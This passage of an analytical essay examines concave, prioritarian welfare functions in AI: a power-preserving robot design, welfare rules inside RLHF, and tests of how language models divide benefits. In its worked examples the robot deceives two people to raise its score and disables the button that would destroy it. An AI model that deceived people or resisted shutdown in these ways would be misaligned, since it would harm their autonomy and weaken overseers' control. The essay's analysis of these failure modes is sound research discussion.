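The protection fails once there is a second beneficiary. If three people have one bit each, the score is −1.5. If the robot takes the last bit from one of them and raises the other two to ten bits each, the score rises to about −1.002. Smaller gains also suffice. If the other two go from two options (one bit) to five, the score is −1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −1.4. The protection also fails if the other person starts below one bit. The robot would take the last bit from one person to give two bits to someone who had none, since (0, 2) scores −1.25 and (1, 0) scores −1.5.

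The curve also gives the last bit no special protection. A ranking that stays the same when everyone gains equally must treat a fall from ten bits to nine like a fall from one to zero, and no gain to an equally powerful person can compensate for either. This is the 50% limit that Nebel and Stefánsson's calibration dilemma implies at γ = 2. A fall from ten bits to nine leaves a person with 512 options instead of 1,024, and few people would call protection against that a minimal right.

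The more power the others already have, the more of them must gain to outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. It takes three people if they have two bits each, 513 at ten bits and 524,289 at twenty. In a society where almost everyone has many options, one person's last bit is therefore fairly secure when only a few others would gain, but still not when a large public would.

A designer can strengthen the protection by using −2^(−ξW), with a parameter ξ (xi) above 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to k other people, who start at one bit each, can never make up for the loss of someone's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. The limit is one other person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. Protecting one person against eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33. At that setting, a small gain counts almost ten times as much for a person with 100 options as for a person with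 107. The calibration dilemma thus reappears in the choice of ξ, because a value high enough to protect one person's last bit against everybody else also turns trivial differences into overwhelming ones, while a value low enough to avoid this lets a handful of people outweigh that bit.

### Concavity over time

The robot looks ahead, so it must also compare power now with power later. In the 2025 version, it sums the 1/X terms at each moment, raises the sum to the exponent η (eta), which is slightly above 1, and negates the result. It then adds up these scores over time, counting later ones slightly less.

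Suppose that two people can either take turns, with one at one bit and the other at two before they swap, or rise together from one bit to two. If η is 1 and later moments count in full, the two plans tie at −1.5. At η = 1.1, the value used in the experiment, taking turns scores −1.457 and rising together scores −1.467. The robot then prefers taking turns, even though this plan keeps the two people unequal at every moment and the other keeps them equal throughout. The extra concavity favours a steady total over time, which can conflict with equality at any one moment.

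For uncertain futures, the robot follows the ex post rule. The 2026 version adds a parameter that can make it more cautious about uncertainty.

### How the robot calculates and chooses

In a small world where every game ends, the robot can work backwards from the final situations. For each earlier situation, it predicts what every person would do under every possible goal and works out how likely each goal is to succeed. It then converts these probabilities into a measure of power and scores its own actions. The 2025 version assumes that people expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This gives the robot a reason to make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons, because people who know what it will do can achieve more.

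In larger worlds, the robot has to learn the same quantities in two phases. It first learns how people would behave given each goal. It then holds that model fixed and learns the effects of its own behaviour while the simulated people's goals keep changing. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second, because the robot's behaviour affects people's power, which in turn affects what the robot learns to do.

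The robot also maximises only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one, in case its measure of power leaves out something important. If an action's long-run score is −q, the probability of choosing it is proportional to q^(−β), and the experiment used β = 5. With the scores above, the robot picks (2, 2) over (1, 3) only 75% of the time.

Under soft choice, the guarantee about the last bit has almost no effect on what the robot does. If two people have one bit each, the score is −1, and taking one person's bit to give the other ten bits scores −1.001. The second outcome is worse, as the proof shows, but with β = 5 the robot would still choose it 49.9% of the time. The 2025 conclusion lists "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the robot's likely behaviours, but this can hold at most for people taken together.

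Heitzig and Potham tested the learning method in a grid world with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. Nobody told the robot that the human wanted to reach a particular square. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, because an open door gave the human access to more squares. This shows that the power measure can lead a robot to help usefully without knowing anyone's goal, at least in a very simple setting. With only one human, the experiment could not test priority to the worse off. The 2026 paper contains proofs but no new experiment, and leaves scalable estimation and empirical testing to a companion paper.

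### What the formulas imply in worked cases

The evidence so far for situations with more than one person is pencil-and-paper analysis. Some results are attractive, such as that the robot splits a resource equally between two people if each extra unit adds as many bits as the last, or fewer. Money might work like this if each payment buys control over one more independent yes-or-no matter.

If resources bring increasing returns, the robot may give everything to one person. In one of the paper's examples, the robot divides one unit between two people, and a share m yields m² bits. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit and scores −1.68, while giving it all to one person scores −1.5. With two units, the equal split scores higher, at −1 against −1.06, because a person left with nothing now gets a whole bit less than under the equal split.

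The robot also limits how many options it offers, since people make more mistakes with long menus. For a person whose accuracy parameter is 3, the optimal number under the formula is about 19. She would then pick the option she wanted 53% of the time, compared with 95% if she had two options. Heitzig and Potham present this limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but the measure assigns far more power to someone who gets the wrong option almost half the time than to someone who chooses reliably between two.

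The robot may ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. With a human error rate of 10%, it asks twice in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version, because the later formula also includes the delay in the successful round.

Concavity can make the robot strongly protective. In another example, a person has 100 options, and the robot could offer her a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. It offers the pill only if the chance that she takes it at any given moment is below about one in a million, compared with about one in ten thousand under a plain sum of options. With a concave objective, an extra option adds little for someone who already has 100, while losing all of them includes losing the first few, which count most.

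The concave score can also make deception more attractive. Suppose two people each have one goal and can choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 75% chance of success. If only one does, the other is certain to succeed and the cooperator has a one-in-three chance. With accurate beliefs about each other, they end up in the unequal outcome. The robot can do better by falsely convincing each that the other will not cooperate, because each then does best to cooperate. This deception raises the plain sum of X only slightly, from 1.111 to 1.125, but it raises the concave score from −10 to −3.6 because it helps the person who would otherwise have a one-in-three chance. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for gaps between people's beliefs and the robot's own model of the truth.

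### Safer, or only fairer

The 2025 design uses a concave curve across people to prevent inequality and soft maximisation to prevent over-optimisation. Concavity also gives some protection against over-optimisation, because it limits what a single mistaken estimate can justify. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that taking one person's last bit will give another person a billion options, a plain sum of options would count this as an enormous improvement. Under the concave score, the imaginary gain to someone who starts at one bit is worth at most half a unit and is always slightly smaller than the loss.

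The cap does not help when the measure of power is wrong for everyone. A robot could raise everyone's measured power by giving each person thousands of trivial choices, and the concave sum would only lead it to distribute those choices evenly. Soft maximisation addresses this problem more directly, but Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot that never fully commits to the best action has some chance of flipping a switch that destroys the world.

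Making the objective concave across people does not make the robot willing to be turned off. In the paper's examples, the robot usually leaves people a working pause button but disables the button that would destroy it, because it counts its own help as part of their power. In one case, a person has 100 options with the robot's help, and there is a one in 1,000 chance at each step that she would use the destroy button. The robot enables that button only if she would keep at least about 92 options without its help. The robot could also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries only it can understand.

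Another proposal aims directly at safety by making an AI's utility concave in its own resources. *Risk-Averse AIs*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues for training systems that would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such a system, if misaligned, might accept a modest payment rather than attempt a risky takeover. If its utility were the square root of its share of the universe, for instance, it would value a guaranteed quarter as much as an even chance of everything or nothing. Forethought describes this risk aversion as an extra line of defence. It concerns one agent's gambles and gives no priority to anyone, so a risk-averse system could still treat the worst-off people badly.

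### When the robot misjudges who is worst off

A concave score is most sensitive to errors about the people who are worst off. Suppose a plan would leave two people with one bit and three bits of power, for a true score of −0.625. If the robot overestimates the first person's power by one bit, it scores the plan at −0.375. If it makes the same mistake about the second person, it scores the plan at −0.5625. The first error changes the score four times as much. When the robot compares many plans, the one it scores highest will therefore tend to be one whose effect on the worst off it has overrated.

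The robot may also fail to detect that someone is powerless. If it estimates her power at ten bits when the true figure is zero, it gives a small gain in her power about a thousandth of the weight it should. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" models of the world and lead to wishful thinking, especially about how people behave. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. A model that exaggerates what poor or disabled people can do with their formal options would make this kind of error, and a steep curve would not correct it, because the curve is applied to the model's estimates.

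The opposite error, underestimating people's power, can make the robot reckless. Suppose that everyone has the same power, and that a plan would either give everyone almost unlimited power or leave everyone with no choices. Ignoring the adjustment over time, a robot that always took the better-scoring option would accept the plan if its chance of failure were below 2^(−W), which is less than one in a thousand when people have ten bits of power. If the robot wrongly believes that they have only one bit, it will accept almost a one in two chance of leaving them all with no choices.

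## Welfare functions in training on many people's preferences

Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to do without people's preferences, but developers of language models depend on them. Once a model can predict text, they commonly refine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people called annotators pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices.
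3. Developers adjust the language model until its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the model of step 1.

The reward model usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. If d is 1, the annotator picks A 73% of the time, and if d is 2, 88% of the time.

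The standard practice is to pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model to them. When annotators disagree, the fitting procedure determines how much weight each side gets, even though nobody has decided how much it should get. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

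### The voting rule inside a single reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule as the Borda count, a voting method. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison with another answer. If every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts.

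Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of the customers who rate its answers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To put numbers on this, suppose that 80 of 100 customers each lose 0.1 units of well-being when an answer covers the grant, and the other 20 each gain 5. The answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. But if the answer covers the grant, the first group loses 8 units in total and the second gains 100. The utilitarian sum favours covering it, and so does every prioritarian sum if the low-income students are worse off. Standard RLHF can therefore fail by both utilitarian and prioritarian standards.

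In that example the annotators always pick the answer they prefer, so the data don't show how strongly they prefer it. Real annotators sometimes pick the other answer, and do so more often when their preference is weak, so their choices give some indication of its strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this helps. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, where β measures how reliably users pick what they prefer. At β = 5, a user facing the largest possible difference in utility picks the better answer more than 99% of the time, yet even the best method may achieve only about 40% of the highest achievable average.

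Nash Learning from Human Feedback attains the best possible guarantee. The "Nash" in its name refers to an equilibrium between two competing policies, not to Nash welfare. RLHF has a much worse guarantee, because its distortion can grow exponentially with β once the model has to stay close to its starting point. These are worst-case results, and distortion may be lower on ordinary data.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a reward model should represent the sum of users' utilities. If that is right, there is a reason to change the standard method, which produces a Borda count instead of a sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) traces the shortfall to the training data. After standard training, giving slightly more weight to some sources of data would raise total welfare, and giving more to others would lower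 it. RLHF makes these effects average to zero, but a utilitarian optimum requires each of them to be zero.

### Maximin over groups

A developer who wants to choose the rule has to keep the groups apart until the rule is applied. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave the best-known early method. It begins with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts her choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments settle. The language model then trains in a loop:

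1. Estimate the average reward that each group gets from the current model.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Update the model to raise that group's reward, and start again.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short reviews. This is a useful improvement, but nobody had to give anything up for it, because the two preferences are compatible.

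The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different tastes in answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each trained model beat the original, judged by each group's preferences.

| Groups | One reward model, equal numbers | One reward model, ten A users per B user | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: A / B | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
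| P2: A / B | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| P3: A / B | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The first column is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of users, although the gap looks largest against the middle column. Compared with the first column, the worse-served group gains 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. The average also rises in all three cases, so there is no visible loss for the better-served group.

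This result is suspiciously good for a rule that ignores everyone except the worst off. A likely explanation is that two accurate reward models replaced one inaccurate one, which would help under any rule. Both the reward models and the rule differ between the systems in the table, so it can't show how much maximin contributed. A comparison with a model trained on the plain average of the two separate rewards would have isolated the effect of maximin. The test also used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 served as both the annotators and the judge.

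### When the worst-served group is also small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. MaxMin-RLHF came close to parity only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. Below that, training still aimed to serve the minority, but there were too few comparisons to learn what the minority wanted.

Mukherjee and colleagues use everyone's data to learn which features of answers people care about, and each group's own data only to learn how much that group cares about each feature. A small group therefore needs less data of its own. The researchers report win rates up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's in tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, with the clearest advantage for small minorities. The objective is still maximin, so the gain comes from better estimation.

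*MPO* (2025) raises more practical objections, that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, add that at each step maximin discards what every group except the worst-off reports. Their method gives every group some weight. It tracks a running average h of each group's past reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and weights the groups in proportion to e^(−10h). A group at 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of a group at 0.9, the ratio that a Kolm-Pollak curve with k = 10 would give. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method returns to a plain average.

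The priority comes entirely from those weights. The formula that combines the weighted rewards slightly favours inequality. With equal weights on two groups, it gives a score of 0.28 when their rewards are 1 and 0, and 0.25 when both rewards are 0.5. So the method favours groups that have done badly so far in training, but it doesn't favour equality in any single answer.

Srewa and colleagues tested the method on two sets of opinion surveys, one comparing countries and the other demographic groups in the United States. The language model had to predict how each group would answer, and its reward depended on how close it came to that group's answers. Across three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, the method raised the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over averaging, and in most configurations it scored higher overall than maximin. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation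 in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had also found that an adaptive rule served the worst group better than averaging did, with lowest scores of roughly 0.89 to 0.94 out of 1.

The 28% is a best case. The target answers were another model's predictions of what each group would say, and matching a country's opinions is not the same as benefiting the people who live there. Still, the results suggest that a moderate rule can give the worst-served group much of the gain it would get under maximin, with a smaller loss to the other groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports narrower gaps between groups just from keeping their reward signals separate during training, which is consistent with the suspicion that this separation explains part of MaxMin-RLHF's success.

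### Nash welfare and power means

The power means, which are the equally distributed equivalents of the γ family, lie between the average and maximin. Their exponent p is 1 − γ, so Nash welfare is the case p = 0.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show that separate rewards for different groups make it possible to identify a compromise that pooled comparisons cannot. Suppose half of a population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the options, because each wins half the time against each of the others. The options also tie when the two groups' rewards are added. Nash welfare, which multiplies the rewards, ranks the compromise B highest, because its product is ¼ and the other two products are zero.

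Zhong and colleagues' algorithm estimates each party's rewards with a margin of error. It then scores every policy by its Nash welfare under the least favourable rewards consistent with the data, and picks the policy with the highest score. This stops it from choosing a policy just because someone's reward is poorly known and might be high. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on the welfare lost through estimation error, and quadrupling each party's comparisons halves that bound. They also credit Bakker and colleagues with using the γ family in 2022 to fine-tune language models towards statements that people with different views could accept.

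Power means are awkward to optimise directly, and changing p normally requires retraining. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, avoid this by setting as a target all combinations of rewards whose power mean reaches a level c. In each round, their algorithm finds the direction from the current rewards to the target and uses it as the weights in an ordinary weighted sum. If one group is furthest behind, the weights shift towards it. Weighted sums are easy to optimise because a developer who already has the best model for each objective can combine the models by multiplying their output probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. The developer can then try another p with almost no new training.

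Most of these methods average a group's reward over all prompts before applying the concave rule. Suppose one group gets 0.9 on cooking questions and 0.1 on medical ones, while another gets 0.5 on both. A rule applied to the averages treats the two groups as equally well served. A rule applied to each answer separately would give priority to the first group's medical questions. This choice is similar to the one between ex ante and ex post prioritarianism.

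### Rewards have no natural zero

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, only the difference between two rewards affects a choice, so adding a constant to all of one person's rewards does not change how well the model fits the data. Shifting the zero point in this way leaves the ranking by sum unchanged but can reverse a ranking by a concave welfare function. Each pair in the table lists one person's reward, then another's.

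| Second person's rewards | Option A | Option B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | A, by 5 to 4 | tie at 4 |
| Lowered by 0.5 | (4, 0.5) | (2, 1.5) | A, by 4.5 to 3.5 | B, by 3 to 2 |
| Raised by 3 | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | A, by 8 to 7 | A, by 16 to 10 |

All three rows predict the same behaviour: the first person picks A 88% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time. A developer cannot learn which row is right from any number of comparisons, yet Nash welfare gives a different result in each. In Zhong and colleagues' example, adding 1 to the second group's rewards makes A the option with the highest Nash welfare, even though it is that group's least favourite. Maximin has the same problem. If a constant raises one group's rewards far enough, that group never has the lowest average, so the training loop never optimises for its rewards.

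Researchers fix the constant by assumption. Zhong and colleagues add the same number C₀ to every party's rewards, large enough to keep them positive, and acknowledge that different values may lead to different policies. For example, if rewards run from −1 to 1 before the addition, Nash welfare with C₀ = 1.1 gives a small gain at the bottom of the range 21 times the weight of the same gain at the top. With C₀ = 10, it gives only 1.2 times the weight, and the rule is close to a plain sum. Choosing a large constant to make sure rewards stay positive therefore removes most of the priority to the worse off.

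Xiong and Singh instead require every objective to have the same average reward under some baseline model. When the objectives are the rewards of different groups, this treats the baseline as serving all groups equally well. If the baseline neglects a minority, the requirement removes from the rewards the disadvantage that a concave rule should correct.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) scores each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group. Subtracting the group's average removes any constant added to that group's rewards and stops a majority from dominating a minority. But it also removes any information about which group is worse off, so the method can treat groups equally but cannot give priority to the worse off.

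The unit is uncertain too. Two annotators may care equally about getting the better of two answers, while one reads carefully and picks it 88% of the time and the other hurries and picks it 73% of the time. The formula records a gap of 2 for the first and 1 for the second. So each rule relies on something that the comparisons leave open:

| Rule | Constant added to one group's rewards | Same constant added to every group's | One group's rewards multiplied |
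|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | no effect | no effect | can change the ranking |
| Nash welfare | can change the ranking | can change the ranking | no effect |
| Other concave power means | can change the ranking | can change the ranking | can change the ranking |
| Maximin | can change the ranking | no effect | can change the ranking |
| Kolm-Pollak | can change the ranking | no effect | can change the ranking |

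Srewa and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Park and colleagues that includes the Kolm-Pollak rule and has a property called translation independence. The property is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only shifts by a constant that all groups share.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences do least to single out particular answers. A group's preferences can appear this way because its members are happy with many different answers or because its annotators were careless. Neither is a reason to think that its members are badly off.

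Srewa and colleagues' survey task avoids the problem because closeness to a group's answers has a fixed zero and unit. For tasks without such a scale, a developer needs another kind of data, such as ratings against described reference points or reports of how well an answer served the person who asked. Without such data, a concave rule applied to learned rewards gives priority to whichever group the normalisation happens to place lowest.

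### The earlier line in fair machine learning

Researchers had applied concave welfare to simpler prediction systems some years before. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, objected that most fairness measures only compare people with one another. In their example, four models give five people these benefits:

| Model | Benefits | Mean | Equally distributed equivalent (square root) |
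|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 each | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| C | 1 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A measure of equality alone ranks A above D, as does maximin, although four of the five people are much better off under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. The square root ranks D above A and still ranks A above B.

Their method trains a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping the average of the concavely transformed benefits above a floor. This is easy to compute because the constraint is convex. In their experiments, raising the floor or making the transformation more concave reduced accuracy but also narrowed the gap between social groups' error rates.

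The zero point is again a choice. For predicted salaries, Heidari and colleagues define the benefit as the prediction minus the true value, plus 1. Suppose one model predicts two people's salaries exactly, while another underestimates one salary by 0.75 and overestimates the other by 1.25. If welfare is the sum of the square roots of the benefits, the two models tie. If the added constant were 10 instead of 1, the inaccurate model would score higher. The constant is explicit in this definition, but in a language model's rewards it can be easy to miss because it is part of a normalisation step.

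*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026), a position paper first posted in 2025, argues that the whole field should adopt welfare as a core criterion. It points out that maximising accuracy already means maximising a welfare function, in which each person gets one unit if the prediction about her is correct and everyone counts equally. In one example, a school uses a model to predict which students would pass an exam because of extra help, and offers the help to them. Accurate predictions maximise the number of successes but take no account of who gets the help or how much passing would matter to each student.

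Their main formula is a weighted sum, with weights that a planner sets according to people's characteristics. This can favour the poor, but it is not prioritarian, because low-income students given double weight would keep it even after the programme had made some of them better off than their classmates. Under a concave function, their extra weight would shrink as their well-being increased. Weights by category are more practical in one respect, since a planner can set them without knowing anyone's level of well-being.

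### Whether satisfied preferences make people better off

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that adding up preferences may not track welfare, or what is normatively acceptable, even if a developer knows exactly how well each answer satisfies each person. For example, a patient may prefer a reassuring reply to one that would send her to a doctor she needs to see. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and revise them as circumstances change. Annotators may also be answering a narrower question, such as which of two replies is less harmful, and developers then treat the answer as an overall preference.

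This objection is more serious for concave rules than for the sum. The sum works as long as changes in satisfaction match changes in well-being, but a concave rule works only if the levels match too. A wealthy user who is hard to please will have low satisfaction with a chatbot, and a destitute user who is grateful for any help will have high satisfaction, so maximin over their rewards gives priority to the wealthy user.

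One reply comes from the tradition that Greaves defends, in which a person's utility is defined as whatever represents her preferences. This reply is of limited help, because economists who measure well-being by preferences usually mean informed preferences about one's own life as a whole, and a choice between two paragraphs on a screen reveals very little about those.

A better reply is that preferences are evidence of what people need. By choosing the answer about grants, the low-income student conveys something about her needs that the developer doesn't know. Developers can improve this evidence by asking people later whether the advice helped. Rosenfeld and Xu's framework allows for this, since utility in their school example can stand for what a student gains from passing. The objection is therefore a reason to collect different data, not to abandon welfare functions. It still counts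 against treating the worst-served group in today's preference data as the worst-off group.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected negotiate and agree on. This does not exclude priority to the worse off, and they list prioritarian ways of eliciting people's judgements among the alternatives to aggregation. Their approach handles the college chatbot well, because a good adviser asks about a student's finances and mentions the grant only to those who need it. A language model can avoid many conflicts between users in this way, by giving different people different answers. The conflict remains when everyone must get the same answer, or when the system is allocating something scarce, such as places on the school's exam programme. The people who negotiate the standard for that system must then decide how much a struggling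 student's gain should count against a larger gain for someone else.

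## How deployed language models distribute benefits, and what developers ask of them

Anyone can test how a language model distributes benefits by giving it something to divide, whatever rule its developer tried to train into it. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested four models from 2024 on ten small problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put to people in 2007. Each problem states what several goods are worth to each person, sometimes adds a small sum of money, and asks for the fairest division. Each model answered every problem 100 times.

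The table gives the percentage of answers that reached the highest possible total, the highest possible level for the worst-off person, and the smallest possible gap between best-off and worst-off. An answer can do more than one of these.

| | Highest total | Best for the worst off | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 34.4 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 | 24.1 | 7.7 |
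| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 14.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 |

All four models neglected equality, but GPT-4o did as much for the worst-off person as humans did. It therefore differs from humans more on equality than on priority to the worst off.

In one problem, only one division of three goods and five units of money puts all three people at 45, for a total of 135. The highest possible total is 140, but reaching it leaves one person with no goods and at most five units of money. Anyone with a γ above about 0.1 prefers the equal division. In the results, 55% of people gave the equal division as their answer, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of Gemini's. The other two models never gave it.

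The models were not maximising the total either, since none reached 140 in more than 16% of its answers. Their explanations suggest a simpler process, in which they tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly and often compared values incorrectly. Such answers therefore partly measure how well a model searches for a solution.

### Equality at everyone's expense

Hosseini and Khanna removed the need to search by offering a menu of divisions and asking for the fairest. One menu had these five options for two people:

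| Levels | Total | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| (80, 40) | 120 | utilitarians, and prioritarians with γ below about 2.1 |
| (45, 65) | 110 | prioritarians with a higher γ, and supporters of maximin |
| (65, 25) | 90 | none of these |
| (45, 40) | 85 | none of these |
| (35, 35) | 70 | someone who cares only about the gap |

GPT-4o chose (35, 35) in more than 60% of its responses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than 70%, although three of the other options are better for both people. This choice is the levelling down that Parfit objected to, and no prioritarian could accept it. When asked instead for the "most desirable" division of the same goods, with no options listed, all four models most often gave (80, 40).

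Another menu listed allocations to three people. GPT-4o chose (45, 45, 25) in 89% of its responses, although (48, 45, 25) was also available. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose (92, 45, 20) in 93% of its responses. Hosseini and Khanna rightly count Gemini's choice as tolerance of inequality, but a prioritarian with a γ below about 2 would make the same choice.

Small changes in format also affected the answers. Requiring a fixed output format changed the most common answer in three of the original ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With that format, Gemini gave one division of the goods 99 times out of 100, but only seven times after the researchers listed the goods in a different order.

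*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) reports choices by GPT-4 that seem to favour a concave rule, Nash welfare, but GPT-4 was probably doing something else, such as looking for a middle option. When Nash welfare and the utilitarian sum favoured different options, GPT-4 chose the Nash option in 60 to 67 of 72 responses, depending on which charts it saw, and never chose the utilitarian one. But when both rules favoured the same option, GPT-4 chose it only 16 to 26 times out of 40, whereas a model that followed Nash welfare would have chosen it there too.

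### Handing out work

The word "fairest" prompts a model to think about fairness. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign questions and mathematics problems to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of unequal ability, over as many as about 100 rounds. The researchers treated each assignment as a benefit, like paid work. They measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of assignments, so a score of 1 means every recipient got the same number, and efficiency as correct answers relative to cost. They compared the models with simple rules but not with people.

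| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Rule: recipients with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but this label does not fit their set-up. If recipients benefit from the assignments themselves, a utilitarian adds up assignments and has no reason to favour productive recipients. The models were also poor at maximising returns. The most efficient scored 69.5, little more than half the score of the last rule in the table. GPT-5 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, so a trade-off between the two measures does not explain its choices. The poor performance may be partly because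 some of the strongest general-purpose models relied too much on the initial ratings they received for each recipient and too little on results.

Changes to the prompt easily shifted the balance between equality and efficiency. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. When they threatened Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties for inequality, its equality score rose from 0.49 to 0.72 and its efficiency fell by about a quarter. Across ten models, threats and promised rewards each raised equality by 0.08 on average, while presenting fairness as a value in itself raised it by only 0.02. A developer could use such prompts to get more equal results, but a user could also use prompts to get less equal ones. A γ estimated under one prompt would therefore be of little use for predicting behaviour under another.

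### A newer model as one of the recipients

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on questions that 150 people had already answered. Each respondent played one of four pirates sharing ten items, and had to say whether its share was acceptable or whether it would swap with another pirate.

GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller model. The models were generally stricter than people. Among shares that met one of three common fairness standards, people accepted 86% when they could see everyone's share, and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. All the models took more than 80% of the available swaps that benefited both sides, while people took fewer than half. But most models never gave up anything to benefit another pirate, and a substantial fraction of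 people did.

Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard a model used also depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often compared it with an equal fraction of the total value or with the other shares. When asked about a swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless they already had the share they valued most.

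This matters for a model that negotiates on someone's behalf, because it may refuse offers that the person would accept. The result is weak evidence about priority to the worse off, because the respondents judged their own shares and the fairness standards in the study take no account of need. Han and colleagues leave impartial judgements to future work.

### Whether models weigh lives equally

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two states of the world they preferred and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped, then fitted a utility to every outcome, much as developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices. For N lives saved in a given country, they fitted the curve

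U(N) = a × ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each country. They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a number of lives in another. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

Critics object to forcing models to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across countries when it could give a neutral answer, but ranked countries when it could not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and found that they answered "equal" or "depends" between 48% and 100% of the time when those options were available.

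This explains why a model might rank countries without having any settled view that some lives matter more. It explains a ten-to-one exchange rate less fully, because a model that used nationality only to break ties would still save ten people rather than one. Mazeika and colleagues can also point out that the largest models' preferences were consistent, with fewer than 1% of sampled triples forming a cycle. But those preferences may reflect something other than how much the models value the lives themselves, because the prompt described the options as observations about the world and asked which implied state the model preferred. News that 1,000 people survived suggests that something had threatened them, and a model may draw different conclusions about the rest of the world depending on the country.

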